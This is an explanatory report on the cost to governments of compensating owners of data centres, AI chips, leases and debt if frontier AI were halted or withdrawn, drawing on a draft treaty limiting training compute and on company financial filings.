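# What it would cost governments to buy out frontier AI in an emergency withdrawal

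## What an AI withdrawal would strand and what a buyout would buy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Companies train and run them in data centres, which house thousands of specialised chips, and investors have paid for these buildings expecting years of revenue. If governments decided the models were too dangerous, they might order them out of use within weeks or months. Much of the property used to train and run them would then lose value, and its owners would have good reason to fight the order in court and in parliament. A buyout, in which governments pay the owners for some or all of their losses, might reduce that resistance.

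The cost of a buyout would depend on how far the withdrawal reaches, how long it lasts, how quickly owners must comply, and which losses governments agree to cover.

### Stranded assets

A stranded asset is one that loses value before the end of its expected life because a rule, a technology or a market has changed. Caldecott's *Introduction to Special Issue*, an overview for a finance journal, describes how several professions use the idea differently. Accountants ask whether an asset's book value exceeds what its owner could recover from it. Energy economists ask whether an investment has stopped earning a return earlier than the investor assumed when deciding to build. American regulators spoke of "stranded costs" in the 1990s, when competition reached the electricity industry and power stations lost value. Whether and how to compensate the utilities was contentious in Congress, according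 to the Congressional Budget Office's *Electric Utilities* (1998).

Most of the later work comes from fossil-fuel finance. In 1989 Krause and colleagues pointed out that a limit on total carbon emissions would make fossil-fuel infrastructure obsolete early and lower share prices, and that governments might have to offer capital owners financial incentives to accept the risk. According to Caldecott, their work was forgotten until the Carbon Tracker Initiative, a financial think tank, arrived at the same idea in 2011 and called it "unburnable carbon". Mark Carney later said, as chair of the Financial Stability Board, that a carbon budget consistent with 2°C of warming would strand the vast majority of oil, gas and coal reserves (quoted on Carbon Tracker's *stranded assets* page). The reasoning applies fairly directly to AI, because a cap on training computation would reduce the value of a data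 centre built for bigger training runs, much as a carbon budget reduces the value of reserves that only pay off above the cap.

Assets also often become stranded without any government order. Caldecott's examples include typewriters, and canals after the railways came. The owners usually get no compensation, because a competitor caused the loss. A withdrawal order differs because a government causes the loss, on a known date, and the owners can ask that government for compensation.

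### The loss on one data centre

The calculation is a subtraction:

Stranded value = value before the withdrawal − value in the best use still permitted afterwards

The second term is the salvage value, which covers much more than scrap. If the owner can still rent the chips out for permitted work, the salvage value is what that work is worth, minus any cost of converting the site.

Suppose a data centre opened last month and cost $100 million, of which $60 million went on AI chips and servers, $30 million on the building with its power and cooling equipment, and $10 million on land and a grid connection. Suppose too that a willing buyer would pay what it cost. These figures, and all those below for the same site, are assumptions chosen to show the mechanism, not estimates of real losses.

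Cost and value match here only because the site is new. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years and the building over twenty, the site is worth $73 million after two years: $36 million for the chips, $27 million for the building and $10 million for the land. A government that refunded the original $100 million at that point would be paying $27 million for value already lost to ordinary ageing.

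### Three scopes of withdrawal

A withdrawal could take any of three forms, listed here from narrowest to broadest. In a training halt, companies train no new frontier models but keep running the ones they have. In a frontier-model withdrawal, they also take the most capable models out of service, while older models and ordinary computing continue. In a full AI shutdown, owners switch off their AI chips or surrender them.

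| Invented data centre, $ million | Before | Training halt | Frontier-model withdrawal | Full AI shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | 60 | 45 | 20 | 0 |
| Building, power and cooling | 30 | 27 | 20 | 12 |
| Land and grid connection | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Total value (salvage value after the withdrawal) | 100 | 82 | 50 | 20 |
| **Stranded value** | – | **18** | **50** | **80** |

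If governments halt training, a data center's owner loses the customers who wanted to train large models and rents the chips to people who run existing ones, presumably at a lower price. If they withdraw frontier models, the owner also loses the best-paying of the remaining customers. A full shutdown makes the chips worthless to the owner, though the building could still house ordinary servers.

At given prices, the loss can only grow from left to right, since each wider scope removes permitted uses and adds none. The size of each step is much less certain. Users who lose a frontier model may switch to an older one, which would keep chip rents up in the middle scope. The loss from a training halt depends heavily on what the owner built. Training needs far faster links between chips than running a finished model does, at least with 2025 methods, so a site with expensive networking for training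 would lose more than the $18 million in the table. A site that already made its money from serving existing models might lose almost nothing.

### What a training halt looks like in a real text

Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe, have drafted a treaty to halt AI training. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

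Their draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Existing models may receive at most 10^23 operations of further training. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The limit is below the frontier of its time. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that about 30 had passed 10^25, ten times the limit. Companies could keep running all of these models but could not improve them much, so their newest products would slowly become outdated.

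The draft enforces the ban through hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips must be in a declared facility open to inspectors, and each country has 120 days to find, list and consolidate its clusters. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. At that price, the invented data centre's $60 million would buy at most 1,920 of them, which is 120 times the limit, so inspectors would have to monitor it. The draft's assumptions about chip speed and utilisation imply that a cluster of that size could reach the banned 10^24 operations in roughly six days.

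The owner would nevertheless keep the hardware. Large data centres would stay in place under private ownership and would be allowed to run old models or do work unrelated to AI. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger monitored facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. The draft is designed to preserve a good deal of the hardware's salvage value.

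Some of its details would still reduce that value. An owner who wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Sales to countries outside the coalition face a presumption of denial, which removes some possible buyers. Nobody may resell parts from decommissioned chips without permission, and inspectors may limit the speed of the links between chips. Other provisions would probably help chips keep their value. The draft restricts research into more efficient AI chips and lets the coalition cap annual production. Chips lose value largely because better ones replace them, so holding back better ones should support the price of old ones. Scher and colleagues do not discuss this effect, but it could make a training halt noticeably cheaper for chip owners than one would estimate from lost customers alone.

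The draft says little about compensating these owners. It notes that the United States might carry out the consolidation under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. An appendix suggests that governments could buy chips outright, or offer inducements such as subsidised electricity to owners who keep their chips but house them in monitored facilities. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price to make sure that nobody repairs them. The draft doesn't estimate the price of any of these measures. Scher and colleagues acknowledge costs to "industry and financial markets" but give no total, and they cite the $500,000 figure for 16 chips mainly to show that few private individuals would cross the threshold. MIRI's summary does not mention compensation.

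These payments also have a narrower purpose than a buyout. They are meant to coax small owners into declaring their hardware. Scher and colleagues, who rate methods of locating chips by their usefulness at different cluster sizes, rate storage and compensation programmes as very useful for clusters of around 16 to 100 H100s and somewhat useful at 1,000. They give the programmes no rating for domestic consolidation at 10,000 and above, where most of the money is. The draft does not propose paying large data centres for lost training business, or shareholders for a fall in the price of their shares.

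### How a halt could become a shutdown

Whether a training halt would be enough depends on what companies have already trained. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft came out, said that banning only training works as long as nobody has trained a dangerous model. Once someone has, a training ban is no longer enough. The draft agrees that if a model could do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. In August 2025, the draft said that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence, but any stronger model since then is a reason to check again.

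The draft could also lead to the widest scope, because owners must power off their chips if inspectors cannot establish that the chips are doing only permitted work. A government that budgeted for the $18 million loss in the example could therefore face the $80 million one if a monitoring method failed, even with no change in the treaty. Scher and colleagues considered going further and destroying existing chips, which would lengthen the time a country needed to break out of the agreement, but decided that the benefit was not clearly worth losing all AI computing.

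### Hurry and duration

A faster withdrawal lowers salvage value even under the same rules. The $50 million loss in the middle column assumes an orderly exit, with time to find new tenants and convert the site. In an emergency, many owners would offer the same kind of chip in the same month to a smaller pool of permitted buyers. Suppose the chips then sell for $8 million instead of $20 million and the building for $14 million instead of $20 million. Salvage value falls to $32 million and stranded value rises to $68 million, $18 million more than in the orderly exit. Owners could wait for prices to recover, but their chips would lose value as they aged. A government could buy the chips itself and release them slowly, which would support prices but require more cash at the start.

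A temporary pause costs less than a permanent withdrawal, but for AI chips the difference soon disappears because, as Scher and colleagues note, they typically last only a few years. Under the ageing assumptions used earlier, and ignoring interest, a full shutdown that ended after two years would cost the invented site $27 million, of which $24 million is for the chips and $3 million for the building. After five years the chips would have lost all their value and the total loss would be $67.5 million, compared with $80 million for a permanent shutdown. Whether a five-year closure is officially temporary therefore matters little to an owner of chips but a great deal to an owner of land and a grid connection.

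The draft agreement has no end date. It would last until researchers had shown over some years that they could make advanced AI safe, with a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues say this could potentially take decades. Anyone valuing today's chips under the agreement should treat the restrictions as permanent. The end date matters a good deal for buildings, and a government unsure of it could pay rent on idle sites each year instead of paying for the whole loss in advance.

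### What the money buys

Compensation shifts the loss from owners to taxpayers. If the invented data centre loses $50 million in value, the owner bears that loss if the government pays nothing, and taxpayers bear it if the government pays in full. The payment itself is a transfer, which uses up no labour or materials. For a single country, this holds only to the extent that its own residents own the assets, because payments to foreign shareholders leave the country. The withdrawal also has real costs, whether or not the government compensates owners. Users lose services they valued, and people have to inspect data centres, move small clusters and build monitored space for them. A buyout adds further real costs, such as valuers, lawyers and the economic drag of higher taxes, but these should be much smaller than the compensation itself.

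Even if a country is rich enough to bear a transfer, its treasury may not be able to borrow the money in time, and the form of the deal affects how much it has to borrow. Suppose the government buys the hypothetical site for its full $100 million and then leases it out for permitted work worth $50 million. The net cost is the same as if it had left the site with its owner and paid $50 million for the loss, but the government has to raise twice as much money up front.

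Governments would also have to decide which loss to pay for, and Scher's talk shows how widely the possible measures can differ. He compared the roughly $10 billion market for CFCs, the ozone-depleting gases that governments phased out under the Montreal Protocol, with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. The comparison conveys how much larger the AI industry is, but it sets the size of a market beside the price investors put on one company's future profits, so the ratio of 400 is a poor guide to relative compensation.

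A government could calculate the cost of a buyout in three ways. The hardware bill would pay owners only for the stranded value of their data centres and chips. The invested-capital bill would return the money that lenders and shareholders put in, without the profits they hoped for. The market-value bill would cover the whole fall in the market value of the companies' shares and debt. These bills overlap, because investors' money paid for the chips and the share price already reflects what the chips can earn. A government would therefore choose one, since adding them together would count some losses twice.

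## Data centres: spending, leases and debt

The hardware bill depends on what data-centre owners have bought, when they bought it, and what else they have promised to buy. The best evidence is the capital expenditure (capex) that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta report every quarter. Capex is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment, servers and chips.

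### Capital spending since 2024

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta reported capital expenditure of just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. The Financial Times put the 2025 total at $410 billion, as reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The companies' October guidance for 2026 adds up to $720–740 billion: about $220 billion from Amazon, $195–205 billion from Alphabet, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135–145 billion from Meta.

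Reports of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 differ, mostly because they measure different things. CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) gives $77.26 billion, while Fitzgerald gives $78.73 billion, which includes finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases). Amazon's own cash flows imply a slightly lower figure, about $75.9 billion, for purchases of property and equipment after deducting sale proceeds and incentives. Amazon subtracts these net purchases from operating cash flow to get free cash flow, so they equal the difference between the two. The results that Amazon (2026) released in October imply net purchases of $210.7 billion in the year to September, and the previous quarter's release from Amazon (2026) implies $169.0 billion in the year to June. Spending in the third quarter was therefore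 $41.7 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, when Amazon spent $34.2 billion according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025), and adding those two amounts gives the $75.9 billion.

The net figure suits a buyout better, since a government has no reason to refund money that the owner has already recovered. On the same basis, Amazon's annual results imply $77.7 billion for 2024 and $128.3 billion for 2025.

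The companies have not yet given spending figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies together are likely to spend $1 trillion, unless the industry deliberately slows down. In *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) modelled AI spending by all buyers at $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. A constant annual growth rate between those figures would give roughly $890 billion in 2027. That is less than Fitzgerald expects from four companies, although his figure includes spending on things other than AI. Forecasts from the spring of 2026 may already be too low.

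The four-company total also leaves out Oracle, SpaceX (with its AI developer xAI) and specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which rent out AI chips. In March, *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) put the combined 2026 capex of the four and Oracle at about $700 billion. The four companies' guidance then totalled at least $640 billion, which leaves at most about $60 billion for Oracle, though both numbers are rounded. Lee and Greenbaum's estimate should cover all these companies because it starts from chip sales rather than a list of buyers.

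### How much of the spending is for AI

A withdrawal would not affect some of these assets. Amazon buys warehouses and delivery equipment as well as data centres. Its cloud arm, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or 65% (Fitzgerald writes 73%, but his figures give 65%). Part of the AWS money pays for ordinary cloud computing, such as databases and websites. Company totals also include employees' laptops, as Bloomberg noted in a December 2025 report, published in Bulgarian as Investor.bg's *Oracle оглавява вълната от наеми на центрове за данни*.

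The companies describe AI's share of their capex only loosely. Alphabet told investors that the vast majority of its third-quarter capex went into technical infrastructure to support AI, and Amazon attributes the past year's increase "primarily" to AI.

AI's share of spending can be estimated from chip sales. Lee and Greenbaum take forecasts of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, assume that Nvidia has 75% of the market, and work out how much building and power the chips would need. This method excludes spending on warehouses, but an error in Nvidia's assumed market share would affect the whole estimate. Another method treats 2024 spending as the ordinary level and counts all growth since then as AI. That works out to an AI share of 66% for 2026, which is probably too low because much of the 2024 spending was already for AI. The calculations below assume an AI share of 50% in 2024, 65% in 2025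 and 80% in 2026. These are guesses consistent with the evidence, and better disclosure could change them considerably.

### Short-lived equipment and long-lived sites

Alphabet estimates a useful life of six years for its servers and networking equipment and seven to 40 years for its data centres. Lee and Greenbaum use about 20 years for buildings and 25 or more for power infrastructure.

Estimates of how spending divides between equipment and sites vary:

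- Alphabet put 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into servers and networking, and 35% into data centres.
- Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, prices a 200-megawatt training campus at $8.2 billion. Computing equipment takes $5.6 billion, the building $2.2 billion and the power connection $0.4 billion, so the site is 32% of the total.
- Lee and Greenbaum assume $80,500 for each chip with its share of the server, drawing 3 kilowatts, plus $15 million per megawatt for buildings and $2.5 million for new power. The site is then about 40% (arithmetic).
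- PGIM's *Currents of Risk* cites a Bloomberg estimate of $2.9 trillion for data centres through 2028, with $1.6 trillion for hardware and $1.3 trillion for infrastructure. Here the site is 45%.

PGIM's infrastructure figure is the highest partly because it includes maintenance. Of the four figures, only Alphabet's 35% describes money a company has actually spent, so the table uses it. The table also assumes that spending was spread evenly over each year and that sites lose value in a straight line over 20 years.

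| Year of spending | Four companies' capex, $ billion | Assumed AI share | Cost of AI sites, $ billion | Value left at end of 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250 | 50% | 44 | 38 |
| 2025 | 410 | 65% | 93 | 86 |
| 2026 (guidance midpoint) | 730 | 80% | 204 | 199 |
| Total (rounded) | 1,390 | – | 341 | 324 |

About 60% of the remaining value comes from spending in 2026 alone, so changing the assumed life has little effect. A life of ten years would lower the total only from $324 billion to $306 billion. Changing the split has a larger effect, with PGIM's 45% raising the total to $416 billion. Waiting would add even more. If the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027 and 85% of it is for AI, their AI sites would be worth roughly $600 billion by the end of that year.

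Sites with other owners add to this total. Applying the 40% site share to Lee and Greenbaum's $765 billion gives $306 billion of AI sites for 2026, 1.5 times the four companies' $204 billion. If the same ratio held in earlier years, AI sites worldwide would be worth about $485 billion at the end of 2026. This rough estimate includes the many buildings that developers own and rent to technology companies.

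Some of this property is unfinished. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), an article on the financial blog Second Order, cites a company filing showing that Alphabet had $145.3 billion of assets under construction or assembly at the end of September 2026. That is more than the $132.0 billion Alphabet spent in the first nine months of the year. An unfinished site hasn't lost value through ageing, but a buyer who doesn't want an AI data centre would probably pay very little for a half-built one.

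### What a site is worth without AI

In a full AI shutdown, the hypothetical data centre's building, land and grid connection kept half their value. Real sites would probably keep less, because AI buildings differ so much from ordinary ones.

Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus holds about 2,000 racks (cabinets of servers), each drawing around 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 kilowatts in older data centres. If an ordinary cloud company filled the same 2,000 positions, it would use only 10 to 20 megawatts, at most a tenth of the supply. It might fit in more racks by removing cooling equipment, but it would still have far more power and liquid cooling than it needed. It would also have little reason to pay more than the cost of building its own hall, which Lee and Greenbaum put at roughly $10 million per megawatt for traditional cloud facilities, compared with $15–20 million for new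 AI ones.

A full shutdown would also put many similar buildings on the market at once. Van Nieuwerburgh cites about 50 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in the United States, with another 36 under construction. Ordinary computing already has its own buildings. Many training campuses are in remote places with cheap power, which suits work that can tolerate delay but not services that need to be near their users.

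The power equipment should hold its value better than the building. Securing grid capacity and permits can take several years, and transformers, switchgear and turbines all have long delivery times. A factory might buy a site for its grid connection. A utility might buy the substation equipment, or keep on-site turbines running and sell their electricity to the grid. But AI companies caused much of the shortage of grid capacity and equipment, so once they stopped competing for both, other buyers would have less reason to pay a premium to avoid the wait.

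In a full shutdown, a site might keep roughly 13% to 40% of its value, based on Lee and Greenbaum's figure of $17.5 million per megawatt for building and power together. At the low end, a buyer uses a tenth of the capacity, so the building sells for $1 million per megawatt, and the power equipment sells for half its cost. At the high end, ordinary tenants take half the capacity at $10 million per megawatt, and the power equipment sells for 80% of its cost. The resale fractions are assumptions, since nobody has had to sell this many AI campuses.

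Losses under the narrower scopes depend on how much AI work is still permitted. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying in October 2026, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." If that shortage is general, customers who run existing models would quickly take over much of the space freed by a training halt. The assumed loss in the table is therefore 5–25% for a training halt, with remote campuses near the top of the range. For a frontier-model withdrawal, the assumed loss is 20–50%, because nobody knows how many users would settle for older models.

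| Scope | Assumed loss of site value | Four companies, $ billion | All owners, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt | 5–25% | 15–80 | 25–120 |
| Frontier-model withdrawal | 20–50% | 65–160 | 95–245 |
| Full AI shutdown | 60–87% | 195–280 | 290–420 |

These losses cover only the sites, not the chips inside them, and assume private buyers. Ramzanali proposes that after a market crash Congress should turn stranded data centres into a public cloud, a government-run computing service. This could also work after a frontier-model withdrawal, when the AI chips could still run older models. It would help much less after a full shutdown, because a public cloud, like any other user, would have to run ordinary servers in AI buildings that suit them poorly.

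Many owners also have reason to doubt that their buildings would have stayed useful for 20 years anyway. Lee and Greenbaum report that developers already find some sites from the past two years inadequate for the next generation of chips. A government could fairly argue that such a building was already worth less than its book value before the withdrawal. That argument would be weaker if a training halt also held back new chips.

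### Leases that have not begun

Companies have committed to far more data centres than they have built. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) puts the future payments on leases that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle have signed but not started at about $1.3 trillion. Under American accounting rules, the tenant reports this promised rent in a footnote, and the lease goes on the balance sheet only when the landlord hands over the building.

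The total has grown quickly. Bloomberg counted about $500 billion in December 2025. Reuters counted $1.09 trillion in August 2026 (Murugaboopathy, *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*), when the same five companies had only $285 billion of lease liabilities on their balance sheets. Meta's own figure was $182.9 billion in March (filing note *Commitments and Contingencies*, 2026) and $355.7 billion six months later.

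| Company | Leases not yet begun, $ billion | Other reported purchase commitments, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 355.7 | 454.5 |
| Microsoft | 329.1 (August count) | no total published |
| Oracle | 260 (August count) | – |
| Amazon | 164.9 | 159.6 for property and equipment; 94.8 for energy, content and software |
| Alphabet | 130.5 | 924.4 |

Figures without a note are for 30 September 2026 and come from Sean's reading of the filings. The August figures are Murugaboopathy's. Amazon's lease figures overstate its data-centre commitments because they include warehouses, offices and aircraft.

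The $1.3 trillion is an undiscounted sum of payments that run for up to 30 years, so adding it to the loss would be a mistake. If the companies paid it evenly over 15 years, starting two years from now, it would be worth about $750 billion today at 6% interest (calculated from assumed dates and an assumed rate).

Even $750 billion is much more than anyone would lose. Suppose a landlord has agreed to build a hall for $2.2 billion and has spent $500 million. If the rent repays the full cost over 15 years at 7% interest, the tenant would report about $3.6 billion in its footnote. If the government bans the project, the landlord can stop building and avoid spending the remaining $1.7 billion. Its property loss is the $500 million minus whatever the unfinished site sells for. The landlord also loses the profit it expected, but a hardware bill would not include that.

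Depending on the terms of the lease, either the tenant must keep paying rent and bears the loss, or the order releases the tenant and the landlord bears it. A government that compensated the tenant for its rent and the landlord for its building would pay twice for the same data hall. Bloomberg reported that some leases also let the tenant escape its obligations under certain conditions, so the footnote totals overstate what is binding.

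Lease commitments also overlap with capex. Meta (2026) includes principal repayments on finance leases in its capex figure, so some of the leases that have not yet started will show up in capex in later years. Adding lease commitments to a capex forecast therefore counts those payments twice.

### Construction, supply and power contracts

Purchase commitments are contracts for equipment, energy or buildings that the supplier has yet to deliver. The companies count them so differently that a total would mean little. Alphabet reports $924.4 billion, with $213.4 billion due within 12 months. It counts the maximum amount where a contract's price or volume can vary, while Amazon counts only the minimum and leaves out orders it can generally cancel. Meta reports $454.5 billion in non-cancellable contracts, with $167.3 billion due by the end of 2027.

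Much of this money would go to chip and server makers. Another part pays for computing in other companies' data centres. Third-party cloud is one of the largest items in Meta's total, and Amazon listed Meta in its October results among the customers with new AWS agreements. If Meta stopped paying for AWS capacity, Amazon would lose revenue from buildings and chips already counted in its own capex.

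Power contracts should be assessed separately because the electricity can be sold to other buyers. In a power purchase agreement, a company agrees to buy electricity from a generator for years ahead. Alphabet's energy agreements run for between three and 26 years, with obligations to 2054, and generally require it to pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less. As an example with invented prices, suppose a data centre operator has agreed to buy one gigawatt around the clock at $70 per megawatt-hour, and after a shutdown the generator can sell the same power for $45. The contract is worth $613 million a year, but resale would reduce the annual loss to $219 million. The loss would be larger if many data centres closed in the same region and pushed the local price down. A government could reduce it by keeping the generators connected and helping them find new customers.

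### Who lent the money

The largest companies used to pay for data centres out of their own cash, but can no longer do so easily. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at $62.4 billion for the year to September 2026, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter.

The biggest technology firms have borrowed mainly by issuing corporate bonds. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reports in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) that they issued more than $100 billion of these bonds in 2025, mostly with terms longer than five years. The whole company is liable for such a bond, so if a data centre closes, Alphabet's bondholders still have a claim on the company's advertising income.

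Other lenders depend more directly on the building. Private credit funds lend investors' money outside the banking system. Securitisations turn the rents or loans on data centres into bonds that are sold to investors. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection of $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2028, about 40% of it debt. That debt includes about $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion of corporate debt and $150 billion of structured finance.

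The average understates the debt on the buildings. Technology companies tend to pay for chips with their own money, while developers borrow for the halls and power connections. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks loans often cover 70–80% of the value of those sites.

Meta sold 80% of its Hyperion project in Louisiana to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 to build a two-gigawatt campus costing about $30 billion, so debt covers about 90% of the cost. The campus costs about $15 million per megawatt. Lee and Greenbaum assume the same amount for buildings alone, so the figure presumably excludes the chips.

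Beignet is a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it. Meta will rent the campus under five successive four-year leases from 2029 and may leave at each renewal. If it leaves, the owner puts the site up for sale, and Meta must cover any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum value. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that Meta has to pay either the rent or the guarantee, yet under current rules neither appears on its balance sheet.

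Meta pays extra interest for this arrangement. The debt yielded 6.58% at issue, which Fortune (2025) described as closer to "junk" bonds, although Standard & Poor's rated it A+. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra interest at more than $5 billion over the life of the bond, and City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* puts it at roughly $6.5 billion. MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?*, an investor's blog post, suggests that lenders wanted a higher yield partly because such a specialised building would be hard to reuse if Meta left. A shutdown would be a more extreme version of this risk, because every other potential AI tenant would leave the market on the same day.

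### Who loses first in a shutdown

On a site with no guarantee, the owners lose money before the lenders do. The following estimates use the loss ranges assumed above for a site with loans worth 75% of its value. A training halt would cost the owners between a fifth and all of their stake, and the lenders would still recover their money. A frontier-model withdrawal would cost the owners at least 80% of their stake and the lenders up to a third of their loans. A full shutdown would cost the owners their whole stake and the lenders 47–83% of their loans.

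Guarantees can change who bears the losses first. In a full shutdown, Hyperion might fetch $4–12 billion against its $27 billion of debt, leaving a gap of $15–23 billion. If Meta's guarantee applied, its shareholders would fill the gap and the lenders might lose nothing. But the guarantee covers Meta's decision to leave at a renewal date. Whether it would also cover a government order, perhaps before the first lease begins, depends on the contract's wording, and both sides would have reason to dispute it because billions of dollars would be at stake. A government could avoid that dispute by paying one sum for each site and letting the courts or the contracts divide it.

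Alphabet also guarantees $48.0 billion of other companies' data-centre leases, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025, and has promised another $27.7 billion, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and takes over the data halls. In a shutdown, these guarantees would move losses from the landlords of financially weak tenants to Alphabet, which is much better able to bear them.

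Companies without a second business or a strong guarantor would fail first. Ramzanali expects specialist cloud companies and data-centre builders to fail even in a crash that stays within the AI industry. Landlords would lose tenants too, because a technology company with too much space can move its work into buildings it owns and let its leases lapse. Pension funds and life insurers finance many private lenders, so some taxpayers who fund a buyout would also receive part of the money.

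Oracle looks like the most exposed of the large tenants. It has promised $260 billion of rent, generally over 15 to 19 years, and has warned that these leases may not match its customers' contracts. One customer, OpenAI, has a deal worth $30 billion a year. At the end of May 2026, Oracle's borrowings were 4.4 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, or 5.7 times including the leases already on its balance sheet. If a government withdrew OpenAI's best models, OpenAI might be unable to pay Oracle, while Oracle would still owe its landlords rent for more than a decade. That could push Oracle into financial distress even if most of its data centres still had some permitted use.

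## AI chips: the installed stock, inventories and orders

AI chips and the servers around them cost more than the buildings that house them, and they lose value much faster. The amount a government would owe for a chip depends on whether the chip is installed, in a warehouse or still on order when the withdrawal begins. The owner of an installed chip has paid the full price. The maker of a chip in a warehouse has paid only the cost of production, and suppliers may have spent nothing yet on a chip that is still on order.

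### The installed stock

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Google and Amazon design their own, Google largely with Broadcom's help, and AMD and China's Huawei also sell AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, covers all five companies in its *AI Chip Sales* dataset and includes Broadcom's work for Google in Google's figures. A new chip can do several times the work of an old one, so Epoch converts its counts into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power.

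In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative AI chip sales above 15 million H100 equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts sales by the end of 2025 higher, at about 20 million. About 16 million of those were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation.

The stock is much larger now. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that rate holds through 2026, companies will have bought about 66 million H100 equivalents by the end of December and will be running about 50 million. Around 70% of the AI computing power ever sold would then be less than a year old. Older chips add little to the total. In the clusters tracked by Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), chips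 of the H100's generation outnumber A100s, the previous generation, by 11 to one.

### Chips in warehouses

Nvidia held $39.7 billion of inventory on 25 October 2026, according to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026). That is twice the $19.8 billion that Game Industry Library's *NVIDIA 10-Q Q3 FY2025* (2025) gives for a year earlier. Finished chips are probably a minority of it. *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that raw materials and half-made products made up 78% of the $31.6 billion total in July, up from 42% a year before. Nvidia was buying scarce memory early for its new Vera Rubin systems.

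Accountants record inventory at cost. Nvidia kept 74.8% of its revenue after production costs in the October quarter, so goods that it sells for $100 appear in its inventory at about $25. A government that refunded each owner's costs would pay about $25 for those goods while Nvidia still held them, and $100 once a customer had received them. Freezing deliveries on the day of the announcement would therefore lower the hardware bill considerably, though Nvidia's shareholders would lose the $75 they expected to make.

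AMD and Broadcom each publish one inventory figure for all their products, so we can only guess at their stocks of AI chips. If Nvidia's competitors hold inventory in proportion to the 25% market share implied by Lee and Greenbaum, they have about $13 billion, bringing the total for all designers to $53 billion. Alphabet now holds inventory too. Fitzgerald quotes the company as saying that inventory for sales of its own chip systems reduced its free cash flow in the third quarter.

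Server makers buy chips and assemble them into racks. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about $143 billion of hardware would be between the chip designers and a working data centre (Nvidia's $107.6 billion of quarterly data-centre revenue, divided by 75%). Much of that hardware has already reached data-centre owners and appears in their capex, so adding the full amount to the installed stock would count that part twice. Unpaid invoices could also be counted twice. Insider reports that customers owed Nvidia $81 billion in October. If a government compensates customers for chips they have not yet paid for, they can use that money to pay Nvidia, which then needs no separate compensation for the debt.

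### Chips on order

Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The figure was $279 billion in July and $119 billion in April. Nvidia attributes the latest increase mainly to memory. It expects $69 billion of the total to fall due by late January 2027, $203 billion in the year to January 2028, $92 billion in the year after that and $26 billion later. The amount due in the year to January 2028 has more than doubled in three months, from the $87 billion listed in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

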